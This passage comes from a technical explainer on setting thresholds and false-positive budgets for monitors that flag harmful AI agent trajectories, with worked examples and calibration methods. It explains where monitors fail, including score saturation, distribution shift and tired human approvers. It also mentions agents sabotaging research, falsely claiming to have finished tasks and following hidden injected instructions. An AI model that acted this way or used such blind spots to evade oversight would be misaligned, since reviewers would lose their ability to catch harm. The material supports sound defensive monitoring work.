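Early flags are less of a failure than they appear from the scores. The researchers examined 21 flags that came well before the window. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's credentials, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. For a team that audits whole trajectories after they finish, an early flag is as good as any other. The timing matters more if a flag sends a reviewer to a run in progress, because the reviewer may see only a draft email and close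 the case.

The timing scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that maximized each score. When the threshold was fixed beforehand, the in-time share fell by about 12 percentage points on average for decomposition, and from 43% to 21% for the monitor that judges the latest action.

### The saturation floor

Pramod and colleagues call the share of benign cases that get the top score the "saturation floor", because no threshold that flags anything can have a lower false-positive rate. On injection attacks, the monitor that judges overall intent had the 63% floor mentioned earlier.

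The team could flag a random selection of the tied cases, but with a floor this high, it could flag only about 1 in 126 of the top-scoring traces while keeping the false-positive rate within 0.5%. Even if every harmful trace scored 10, recall would be 0.8%, hardly better than choosing traces at random. Averaging several ratings doesn't necessarily help either. The benchmark's scores were already averages of five ratings, and a score of 10 means that all five ratings were 10.

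Gaps between scores can cause a similar problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one whole-number rating per message and had an AUROC of 0.945 on decomposition attacks. A threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of benign traces and a threshold of 10 flagged none, so the researchers had to use 10. At that threshold, recall was 55%, compared with over 90% for most of the other models with the same prompt.

Saturation also explains the benchmark's choice of 10%. Pramod and colleagues call it the loosest common budget at which most of their monitors have a usable threshold. At 2%, the three main Gemma prompts had a usable threshold in only one of the six combinations of prompt and attack type. The 10% figure therefore reflects the monitors' limits, and a team with a smaller budget can't assume that any of them would work.

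Before settling on a false-positive budget, a team can check whether its monitor's scores are fine enough to meet it. The team takes benign cases from its own traffic, calculates one score for each alarm unit, and finds the share with the top score. If that share is above the budget, the monitor needs a different prompt or a finer scale. The team should then list the false-positive rate at each of the next few scores to see whether there is a large gap around the budget.

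The sample of benign cases has to be large enough to measure the chosen false-positive rate. A limit of 0.5% allows only five false alarms in a thousand benign cases. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors were at least 90% confident of sabotage in 2 of 55 sabotaged projects and in none of 49 benign ones. The paper does not treat this as a false-positive rate of zero. Even if the true rate were 6%, a sample of 49 benign projects would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

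Counting the distinct scores is another quick check, and it doesn't require knowing which traces are harmful. When Pramod and colleagues ran one monitor on Qwen3.6 with reasoning mode on, the model used up its output limit before giving a score, and the software recorded the minimum score. AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10.

### Reported rates and review capacity

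Recent papers mostly report recall at false-positive rates between 1% and 10%. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, improved weak monitors by adding hints from security tools to the transcripts the monitors read. They report recall at a 5% false-positive rate, based on 620 benign trajectories, and justify a low rate on the grounds that human supervisors have limited time. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, uses recall at a 1% false-positive rate as its main measure because a false positive can mean wrongly accusing someone of using AI.

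The table shows how many false alarms each false-positive rate would produce if applied to the example's 100,000 cases a day, and how many reviewers would be needed if each audited 20 a day. The example has 25 reviewers.

| Source | Rates reported | False alarms per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARB* | 1% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chegini and colleagues | 1%, 3%, 5% | 1,000 to 5,000 | 50 to 250 |
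| Ben-Levi and colleagues | 5% | 5,000 | 250 |
| Gao | 5%, 10% | 5,000 to 10,000 | 250 to 500 |
| Pramod and colleagues | 10% | 10,000 | 500 |

None of these rates fits the example's budget. A rate of 10% would suit an organisation with 5,000 cases a day and the same 25 reviewers, or one that considered a catch worth more than 9,000 audits. For most others, recall at 10% is measured at a threshold too loose to use for human review. The choice of such loose rates may be partly practical, because 620 benign trajectories allow 31 false alarms at 5% but none at 0.1%.

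Some papers don't fix a false-positive rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each monitor, which makes two monitors hard to compare if one has fewer misses and the other fewer false alarms. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go wrong, reports that a language-model judge caught 95.4% of harmful runs at a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Harmful runs made up 8.1% of the total, which *StepShield* calls a realistic base rate, so about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. If 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, as in the example, fewer than 1 alert in 500 would be correct.

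Other papers take the false-positive rate from something outside the monitor. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each threshold so that the monitor flags as many benign prompts as the model refused. This shows whether the monitor catches anything that the model's refusals miss at the same number of false alarms.

Comparing monitors at a fixed review budget is closer to what a review team needs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, for the same amount of human review, simple text classifiers caught four to eight times as many cases of agents falsely saying they had finished a task as the best language-model judge did. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) takes alarms that a monitor has already raised and counts how many false ones each method finds when people review the top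 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. Reporting results at several budgets lets readers use the one closest to their own.

Sending reviewers far more cases than they can examine carefully is risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers responded to approval prompts for a coding agent's commands. One of the prompts contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were busy with a coding task, so trained auditors would probably do better, but the decline over a session is a reason not to set review budgets that rely on quick approvals.

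### A loose rate for an automated first stage

The best defence of a false-positive rate like 10% is that a second, more careful monitor can check the flags before any go to people, so the first monitor can raise many false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that uses this design to block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. In one version, a small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The final version uses a probe as its first stage. That whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 50 cases a day in the example.

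Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for both stages of another system, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged.

| | Benign actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
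| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases. The final false-positive rate of 0.4% applies to single actions, so it does not show that the monitor would fit the example's budget. If a trajectory contained ten checked actions and the errors were independent, about 3.9% of benign trajectories would have at least one blocked action. Anthropic can tolerate this because a wrongly blocked agent usually tries another approach, whereas a flag for human review requires an audit.

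Two monitoring stages can also achieve higher recall than one at the same false-positive rate. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, explains that if the stages make independent errors, their recalls multiply and so do their false-positive rates. In the example, the first monitor could run at a false-positive rate of 10%, with a recall of 0.89. A second monitor of the same quality, with independent errors, could run at 5%, with a recall of 0.80. Together they would have a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a recall of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for one monitor at that rate.

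Independence is hard to achieve. Two models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, even with different prompts. *Agentic Security* recommends that the second stage come from another provider, use a different kind of evidence, or be a rule-based check. Even a small overlap in mistakes is enough to overload the reviewers. If the second monitor repeated the first one's mistake on 1 in 10 false alarms and judged the rest independently, about 1,450 false alarms a day would reach people instead of 500.

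## Why maximising F1 gives a different threshold

The F1 rule requires neither costs nor a limit on false alarms, only a set of labelled cases on which to find the threshold with the highest F1. As the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1 works out as

F1 = 2 × harmful cases caught ÷ (cases flagged + all harmful cases).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. At the example's threshold of 2.58, recall is 0.47 and precision is 0.0093. Their ordinary average is 0.24, but F1 is only 0.018. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) traces the measure to van Rijsbergen's 1974 work on information retrieval. F1 became popular in that field because relevant documents are rare and a good search has to find them without returning too much else.

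### Half the best F1

Suppose a monitor gives the true probability that each case is harmful, and a team flags cases in order from most to least likely to be harmful. Flagging one more case with probability p adds 2p on average to F1's numerator and exactly 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 if 2p is larger than the current F1, so the team should keep flagging until p falls to half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general result that with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the best attainable F1. Ye and colleagues show that scores that aren't probabilities can reach the same F1 if they rank the cases in the same order.

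In the example, a trajectory scoring 4.93 has a 50% chance of being harmful. F1 at that threshold is about 0.015, so the chance of harm is far above half of F1, and a team maximising F1 should flag many more trajectories. A threshold of 2.58 is too low, because the chance of harm there is 0.27% and half of F1 is 0.9%. F1 peaks at 0.106 with a threshold of 3.78, where the chance of harm is 5.3%, equal to half of F1.

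At that threshold, the monitor flags about nine trajectories a day and catches one of the ten harmful ones. About 490 of the 500 audits go unused. If each audit costs $100 and each catch is worth $100,000, auditing the nine flagged trajectories nets $99,000 a day, compared with $419,000 for using the whole budget.

### A monitor that knows nothing

Lipton and colleagues also prove that if a classifier gives every case the same score, flagging everything maximises expected F1. Flagging at random finds harmful cases in proportion to the number flagged. The denominator of F1 grows more slowly because it includes the fixed number of harmful cases, so F1 always rises with more flags. In the example, flagging 500 random trajectories gives an F1 of about 0.000196, and flagging all 100,000 gives 0.000200. Reviewers would have 200 times as much work for an F1 gain of 0.000004.

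This could happen if a monitor breaks. When the reasoning monitor described earlier ran out of output before giving a score, its AUROC fell to 0.5. Automatically retuning such a monitor for F1 would tend to push its threshold to the bottom of the scale. In Lipton and colleagues' case study of tagging medical articles with 26,853 possible labels, the rule often assigned rare labels when the features needed to predict them were missing.

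F1 can also be high for an uninformative monitor. If a share π of cases is harmful, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 2π ÷ (1 + π), which is 0.67 on a test set that is half harmful. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, considers any system below this level ineffective. In *StepShield*, a pattern-matching guard with 847 rules had an F1 of 0.65 on such a set, and a hybrid of that guard and a language model had 0.69. The benchmark's random baseline flags half of the runs and has an F1 of 0.50, so the pattern-matching guard looks better than chance, even though flagging every run would have scored higher.

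### Tuning on a test set that is half harmful

The threshold that maximises F1 depends heavily on the ratio of harmful to benign cases, and test sets often contain similar numbers of both. If the example's monitor is tuned on equal numbers of each, F1 peaks at 0.895 with a threshold of 1.17. On real traffic, this threshold flags about 12,200 trajectories a day, 24 times what the reviewers can audit. It catches nine of the ten harmful ones, but F1 falls to 0.0015.

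Maximising F1 therefore produces either 9 or 12,200 flags a day from the same monitor, depending only on the mix of cases in the tuning data. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason.

A team can correct for the mix without collecting new data by using the formula from Bayes' theorem given earlier to calculate precision at a chosen prevalence from a monitor's recall and false-positive rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour, and *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results at prevalences of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Like Elkan's correction, this works only if each group's scores keep the same distribution. Correcting F1 to a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 brings the example's threshold back to 3.78, which fixes the overload but leaves nearly all of the audit budget unused.

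### The price F1 puts on a catch

Like any threshold, the one that maximises F1 implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) shows that maximising F1 is the same as minimising expected cost when a miss has cost 1 − F/2 and a false alarm has cost F/2, where F is the best attainable F1. In the example, a miss then counts as much as 18 false alarms. A correct flag also uses an audit, so the implied value of a catch is one audit higher, at 2 ÷ F, or 19 audits.

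Nobody chooses this price. It changes whenever the prevalence or the monitor does:

| Situation | Best F1 | Threshold | Flags per day | Harmful cases caught per day | Implied value of a catch, in audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.11 | 3.78 | 9 | 1.0 of 10 | 19 |
| Ten times the prevalence | 0.25 | 3.24 | 83 | 23 of 100 | 8 |
| 2% of trajectories harmful | 0.56 | 2.43 | 1,800 | 1,060 of 2,000 | 3.6 |
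| Better monitor (harmful mean 3.5) | 0.38 | 3.97 | 7 | 3.2 of 10 | 5.3 |

When we maximise F1, a better monitor makes each catch count for less, even though a harmful trajectory does the same damage. A catch can be worth as little as two audits, because F1 cannot exceed 1, whereas the 500-audit budget implies that a catch is worth about 364 audits.

Lipton and colleagues point out that, oddly, whether the rule flags a case depends on the other cases in the batch. In their example, the rule flags a case with a 10% chance of being positive if that is the highest probability in the batch. It doesn't flag the same case in a large batch where every other case has a 50% chance, because the threshold there is about one third.

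As harm becomes more common, the F1 rule therefore flags a trajectory only at a higher probability of harm. In the original example, it flags a trajectory with a 10% chance of being harmful. If harm becomes ten times as common, the probability threshold rises from 5.3% to 12.6%, and a trajectory with the same 10% chance goes unread. A team with a full workload might have to accept this, but here more than 400 audits a day are unused. Under the expected-cost rule, the probability threshold would stay the same unless the costs changed or the reviewers ran out of time.

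Ferrer finds another problem by rewriting F1 in terms of expected cost. When misses and false alarms are weighted equally, 1 − F1 equals the expected cost divided by the sum of the prevalence and the share of cases flagged. So if two systems have the same expected cost, the one that flags more cases has the higher F1. Ferrer compares three systems that each make 90 errors on a test set of 100 positive and 900 negative cases. The system with 90 false alarms and no misses has an F1 of 0.69, the one with 45 of each has 0.55, and the one with 90 misses and no false alarms has 0.18.

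A safety team would probably agree with that order, since misses are worse than false alarms. Ferrer recommends explicitly giving misses a higher cost. The team can then see how heavily misses are weighted and use the same weight on every dataset.

### StepShield and the base rate

The language-model judge in *StepShield* shows how much a good F1 can conceal. The recall of 95.4% and false-positive rate of 5.6% given earlier come from 108 runs in which a coding agent went rogue and 108 matched clean runs. If those two rates stay the same, F1 falls as harm becomes rarer:

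| Share of runs that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8.1%, the benchmark's "realistic" rate | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

On the example's traffic, the judge would flag about 5,600 runs a day, 11 times the audit budget. With unlimited reviewers, whether auditing them all is worthwhile depends on the value of a catch relative to the cost of an audit. If a catch is worth $100,000 and an audit costs $100, auditing every flag gains a net $390,000 or so a day. If a catch is worth $36,400, it loses more than $200,000 a day, so the organisation would be better off not using the judge at that threshold.

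Even the precision of 0.60 is uncertain. The false-positive rate comes from six false alarms in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%. On the benchmark's larger set of paired runs, the same judge had a false-positive rate of 36.4% and a recall of 62%, which would give a precision of 0.13 at a prevalence of 8.1%. *StepShield* attributes the gap to unusually difficult clean runs in the larger set and describes the smaller set as unbiased. A deployed monitor may well encounter difficult clean runs too.

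The fall in precision at low prevalence follows from Axelsson's base-rate argument. The longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), assumes that one security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to all the alarms. Nobody had tested how such officers cope with false alarms, so Axelsson drew on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

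Calculating F1 at the true prevalence accounts for the base rate, but it doesn't meet that standard either, because only 11% of flags are correct at the threshold of 3.78. However, reviewers whose whole job is to audit flags may tolerate more false alarms than an officer interrupted during other work.

Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The same could happen with AI agents if their routine work grows faster than the number of harmful runs. The F1 threshold would then rise further, and the monitor would catch a smaller share of the harmful runs.

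### The g-mean alternative

Some researchers avoid the effect of prevalence by using the g-mean instead, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of benign cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. OpenAI researchers chose it over F1 in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which measures how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from sources such as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

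The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains the choice with five imaginary models. A monitor catches 99% of each model's bad behaviour and correctly clears 99% of its good behaviour, so all five are equally easy to monitor. The first model misbehaves 90% of the time and the last 1% of the time. The g-mean is 0.99 for both, but F1 is 0.99 for the first and 0.66 for the last (the post gives 0.33, but its own formula gives 0.66). F1 would therefore make the best-behaved model look the hardest to monitor.

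That is a good reason to compare models using the g-mean. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared g-mean to test whether models trained to reason more briefly still reveal when a hint has influenced their answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same measure to study how training affects monitorability. Training can change how often a model misbehaves or follows a hint. If the measure also depended on that frequency, it would be hard to tell whether the behaviour had become more or less visible.

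The g-mean ignores prevalence and review capacity, which both matter when choosing an alarm threshold. In the example, it peaks at a threshold of 1.25, the same as when misses are weighted by how rare harm is. At that threshold, the monitor catches 89% of harmful trajectories and correctly clears 89% of benign ones, but it sends reviewers about 10,600 flags a day. The threshold would stay the same if harm were a hundred times as common, so the implied value of a catch would fall from about 10,000 audits to about 100.

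*CoT monitorability* also warns that the g-mean gives the same score to a monitor that catches 64% of bad behaviour with no false alarms and one that catches 80% and correctly clears 80% of good behaviour. Its concern is the 36% that the first monitor misses, but the first would be far better for the example's reviewers. It would send them about six flags a day, all correct, while the second would send about 20,000.

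### Where F1 is still useful

F1 does have advantages. It ignores true negatives. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) considers this appropriate for tasks such as fraud detection, where there may be a huge number of unflagged legitimate transactions. A monitor that never flags anything has an F1 of 0, despite its high accuracy. The paper also shows that F ÷ (2 − F), where F is F1, is the share of cases that are harmful, flagged or both that the monitor correctly flags as harmful. This share ranks systems in the same order as F1 and is easier to explain. At the example's best F1, it is about 1 in 18.

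Researchers can also use F1 to compare monitors on a fixed test set, where the prevalence is the same for all of them, but the resulting ranking may not be useful for real traffic. With 500 audits a day, monitor B from the previous section caught far more harm than monitor A. On a test set that is half harmful, however, the best F1 is 0.917 for A and 0.910 for B, so F1 would rank A higher. At the true prevalence, the best F1 is 0.005 for A and 0.57 for B, which correctly ranks B higher.

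The ranking of two judges in *StepShield* reverses in the same way. On the half-harmful test set, F1 is 0.95 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.93 with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. At a prevalence of 8.1%, F1 falls to 0.74 with GPT-4.1-mini but only to 0.89 with o4-mini, because o4-mini raised only one false alarm in 108 clean runs. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the example illustrates how a small difference in F1 on a balanced set can favour the wrong monitor. Comparing F1 is safer if the test set is built or weighted to match the expected prevalence. If the number of audits is also known, comparing recall within that number is more direct.

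People may also choose F1 because they don't know how bad each kind of error is, but maximising F1 still gives each kind a relative weight. A team that can't estimate how bad the errors are usually knows how many audits its reviewers can do, and this is enough to set a threshold. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, reports F1 alongside precision and recall but doesn't recommend the setup with the highest F1. It suggests one option that keeps recall high at low cost and another that maximises recall before precision collapses, because a missed violation does more harm than an unnecessary check.

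### Giving recall more weight

F-beta is a version of F1 that gives recall more weight when β is above 1. In terms of counts, it is

F-beta = (1 + β²) × harmful cases caught ÷ (β² × all harmful cases + cases flagged).

*RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that scan code for security flaws, argues for β = 2 or 3 because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. The costs derived by Puthiya Parambath and colleagues imply that the best probability threshold is the highest attainable F-beta divided by 1 + β². In the example, this gives:

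| β | Threshold | Flags per day | Harmful cases caught per day | Implied value of a catch, in audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.78 | 9 | 1.0 | 19 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 29 | 1.7 | 41 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 57 | 2.2 | 66 |
| 11 | 2.58 | 505 | 4.7 | 364 |

Raising β to 3 more than doubles the number of harmful trajectories caught but leaves almost 90% of the audits unused. Using the whole budget requires a β of about 11. Finding that value requires knowing the budget, which already determines the threshold without F-beta.

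β would also need regular adjustment. If harm became ten times as common, a β of 11 would produce about 3,070 flags a day and imply that a catch is worth 207 audits instead of 364. Published comparisons can therefore use F-beta to reflect the greater importance of misses, but the same β implies a different trade-off between misses and false alarms when the rate of harm changes.

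## Fixing the threshold from a limited calibration set

Every threshold in the example so far was set as if the team knew exactly how benign scores are distributed. In practice, the team has to estimate that distribution from a calibration set, a group of labelled cases that it keeps out of the monitor's development and uses only to set the threshold. The stricter the limit on false alarms, the fewer of these cases score high enough to help determine the threshold.

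Suppose the organisation has 2,000 benign trajectories for calibration and wants a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%. The obvious threshold is the eleventh-highest score, which leaves exactly ten trajectories, or 0.5%, above it. If many teams did this, each with its own calibration set, about 58% of them would have a false-positive rate above 0.5% on real traffic, even if that traffic came from the same distribution as the calibration data.

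A threshold set at the eleventh-highest score among 2,000 benign trajectories can miss the 0.5% false alarm target by chance. The threshold that truly gives 0.5% is 2.58. On average, ten of the 2,000 trajectories score above it, but one set may have seven and another fourteen. Whenever a set has ten or fewer, its eleventh-highest score is below 2.58, so the monitor flags too many benign trajectories. In nine sets out of ten, the true rate would be between 0.31% and 0.85%, or 310 to 850 false alarms a day.

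Tong and colleagues, whose simulations showed the same failure, also tried cross-validation. They split the benign cases into five groups, measured the false-positive rate in each and averaged the results. About half of the thresholds chosen this way still exceeded the false-positive limit, because averaging over groups of the same cases doesn't remove the sampling error.

### The order-statistic method

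Tong and colleagues' solution is to choose a somewhat higher threshold, with a margin just large enough that exceeding the limit becomes unlikely. It works with any monitor that produces scores:

1. Choose the limit α and the acceptable chance δ (delta) of exceeding it, for example 5%.
2. Set aside n benign cases that played no part in building the monitor. If the monitor needs training, the method uses half of the benign cases for that and the other half here.
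3. Score these cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each position k in the list, calculate the chance v(k) that a threshold at the kth score would exceed α.
5. Use the lowest position where v(k) is at most δ, and flag every new case that scores above it.

The formula for the fourth step is

v(k) = sum, for j from k to n, of (n choose j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j).

This is the chance that at least k of the n benign scores fall below the true threshold for α. If they do, the kth score is one of them, so it is too low. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. If several cases can have the same score, the real chance of exceeding the limit is at most v(k).

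With 2,000 calibration cases and a 0.5% limit on the false-positive rate, a threshold at the sixth-highest score has a 6.7% chance of producing a rate above the limit, and one at the fifth-highest has a 2.9% chance. At 95% confidence, the team therefore has to use the fifth-highest score. Four cases score above it, so the measured false-positive rate is 0.2%.

A small calibration set may have no score high enough. The chance that all n benign scores fall below the true threshold is (1 − α)^n. If this is more than δ, even the highest score is too risky, so the method needs

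n ≥ log(δ) ÷ log(1 − α).

To keep the false alarm rate under a chosen limit with 95% confidence, the calibration set needs at least 59 benign cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1%, 598 for 0.5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases.

Having the minimum number of cases only makes it possible to set a threshold. The table shows what different numbers of cases would achieve in the example, with a limit of 0.5% and 95% confidence.

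| Benign calibration cases | Threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | Highest score | 0.17% | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 5th-highest | 0.25% | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 39th-highest | 0.39% | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 464th-highest | 0.46% | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 2.58 exactly | 0.50% | 0.47 |

### What the safety margin costs a review team

With 2,000 cases, the margin lowers recall from 0.47 to about 0.38. The monitor misses nearly one more harmful trajectory a day, and about half of the 500 audits go unused. If an audit costs $100 and catching a harmful trajectory is worth $100,000, the organisation loses about $65,000 a day.

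A review team gives up a lot of recall if it adds a margin to the threshold to avoid a queue. Suppose the team instead sets the threshold at the tenth-highest calibration score, which gives an average false-positive rate of almost exactly 0.5%. There is about a 1 in 20 chance that it will get 790 or more false alarms a day. The reviewers would notice this on the first day. They could audit the 500 highest scores, leave the rest and raise the threshold the next morning. The margin, however, lowers recall every day, and nobody sees the harmful trajectories it lets through.

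Because harm is this rare, the team can limit all flags instead of false alarms. This requires no labels, so the team can set the threshold using live traffic, which provides much more data. One day's 100,000 scores are enough to keep the flagged share between about 0.46% and 0.54%. The 2,000 labelled cases are then mainly useful before launch, when the team has no live traffic to measure.

High confidence matters more if a flag stops an agent automatically, because each extra false alarm then interrupts someone's work before anyone can intervene. It also makes sense if the organisation has promised a customer or regulator a maximum false-positive rate, or if harm is so common that unlabelled traffic can no longer be used to approximate benign traffic.

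### Control on average

A less strict method, conformal risk control, keeps the false-positive rate within the limit on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. For false alarms, it chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 2,000 benign calibration cases and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which allows nine false alarms among those cases. A new benign trajectory is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 10 in 2,001, or just under 0.5%.

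The true rate still exceeds 0.5% for about 46% of calibration sets. A team has only one set at a time, so if it draws one of these, it stays above the limit until it recalibrates. But the method needs only about a third as many benign cases as 95% confidence requires, because a threshold can be set once 1 ÷ (n + 1) is within the limit. That takes 19 cases for a limit of 5% and 199 for 0.5%.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of control on monitors that follow a model's output as it appears. A separate verifier model rates the output's safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating drops below a threshold. For high-confidence control, the paper used a general statistical bound on the false-alarm rate instead of the order-statistic formula.

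They compared these two methods with two versions of e-valuator, a more complex monitor that uses the whole history of ratings. It trains a classifier for each step to estimate how much more likely the ratings so far would be if the output failed than if it succeeded.

In the main test, monitors had to detect wrong solutions to maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both single-threshold methods kept false alarms within the limit, in the sense each one guarantees. One version of e-valuator exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, although in theory it should not. A likely reason is that the theory requires the true likelihood ratio, while the monitor uses only an estimate.

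Control on average caught more wrong solutions than control at high confidence, as expected from its lower margin. The e-valuator monitors caught even more, but much later than the single-threshold monitors, which typically raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution. This timing matters if the alarm is meant to stop the output before a user relies on it.

The quality of the ratings made a larger difference than the calibration method. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in a dataset rated by a verifier trained for that task. They caught less than 80% in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful behaviour, which were rated by the general safety classifier Llama Guard. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths verifier with Mistral's own confidence in each word, recall at a false-alarm limit of 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%. That experiment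 tested no limit below 5%, so it provides little evidence about limits as strict as the example's 0.5%.

The same methods can limit misses instead if the calibration cases are harmful ones. By the formula above, a team that wants at most 20% misses at 95% confidence needs at least 14 independent harmful cases. Few cases are enough because the limit is loose, but they have to resemble the harm that occurs in deployment. In the Neyman-Pearson example, catching 80% of harmful trajectories would also take nearly ten times the available reviewers.

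### Four activation monitors with thresholds fixed in advance

Gao applied the order-statistic method to real monitors, at 95% confidence and with limits of 5% and 10%. The table gives results for monitors that combine a model's activations with the text it can see. Gao measured the rates on test data after fixing the thresholds.

| Test | What the monitor predicts | Benign calibration cases | AUROC | 5% limit: false-positive rate, recall | 10% limit: false-positive rate, recall |
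|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 0.642 | 2.3%, 0.742 |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 0.719 | 9.1%, 0.782 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out a hidden instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 0.026 | 20.0%, 0.579 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent's task will fail | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

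Gao had required a recall of at least 0.80 at both limits, and no monitor achieved it. The reasons differ, and only some concern the monitors.

On Models Under Pressure, the calibration set was barely large enough for a 5% limit, so the method had to use the highest of the 69 benign scores as the threshold. The actual false-positive rate was only 0.7%. The recall of 0.642 for Gao's monitor is therefore not directly comparable with the example's 0.80 at 5%. At 0.7%, the example's monitor would have a recall of only 0.51. More calibration cases would probably have raised the recall of Gao's monitor without any change to the monitor.

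The LASR test had 372 cases, so its margin was smaller. Gao also reported thresholds without the confidence margin for the monitor that used activations alone. At the 10% limit, dropping the margin raised recall from 0.78 to 0.81 but also raised the false-positive rate to 11.4%. At the 5% limit, recall rose from 0.72 to 0.75, still short of 0.80. Gao concluded that the shortfall at 5% came mainly from overlap between the two groups' scores, which more calibration data cannot fix.

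Gao also tried training the LASR monitor for false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 0.78 to 0.81. When the monitor was trained for rates up to 5%, recall fell from 0.72 to 0.57. Gao ran these experiments after seeing the test results, so they are only weak evidence that training for a particular operating point can help.

The 95% guarantee covers bad luck in sampling, but not a change in the kind of cases, whether between two datasets or after launch. Benign scores evidently shifted in AgentDojo, where the test used different user tasks from the calibration set. For the 10% false-positive limit, the method set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 benign calibration scores, which should have given a false-positive rate of about 5% on average. Instead, the activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases (18.7%), and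 the text-only and combined monitors each flagged 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%.

An average over all tasks can also hide where the false alarms occur. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms in 75 benign cases, a rate of 2.7%. Both were on tasks in the workplace chat app Slack, where the rate was 14%.

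The monitor that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit averaged activations over the whole request. It caught four at the 10% limit. Gao had designated this version as a secondary analysis beforehand. The number of attempts per case also affected recall. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor's recall was 0.05 with ten attempts per case and 0.36 with one, though the one-attempt test had only 14 unsafe cases.

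On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao's team had only 23 independent groups of benign tasks, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on the false-positive rate and the 59 needed for 5%. Counting steps can make the data look much larger, since the test set had 2,237 scored steps but only 28 independent benign groups. The team left the monitor without a threshold, so it flagged nothing, and did not count its false-positive rate of zero as a success. Controlling the false-positive rate only on average would have allowed a threshold at either limit.

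Activations can still be useful for monitoring. On Models Under Pressure, adding them to a simple text classifier raised recall at the 5% limit from 0.38 to 0.64. But the results above show that a team has to judge a threshold by the rate it produced, not the limit it was meant to meet.

### Abstaining or extrapolating

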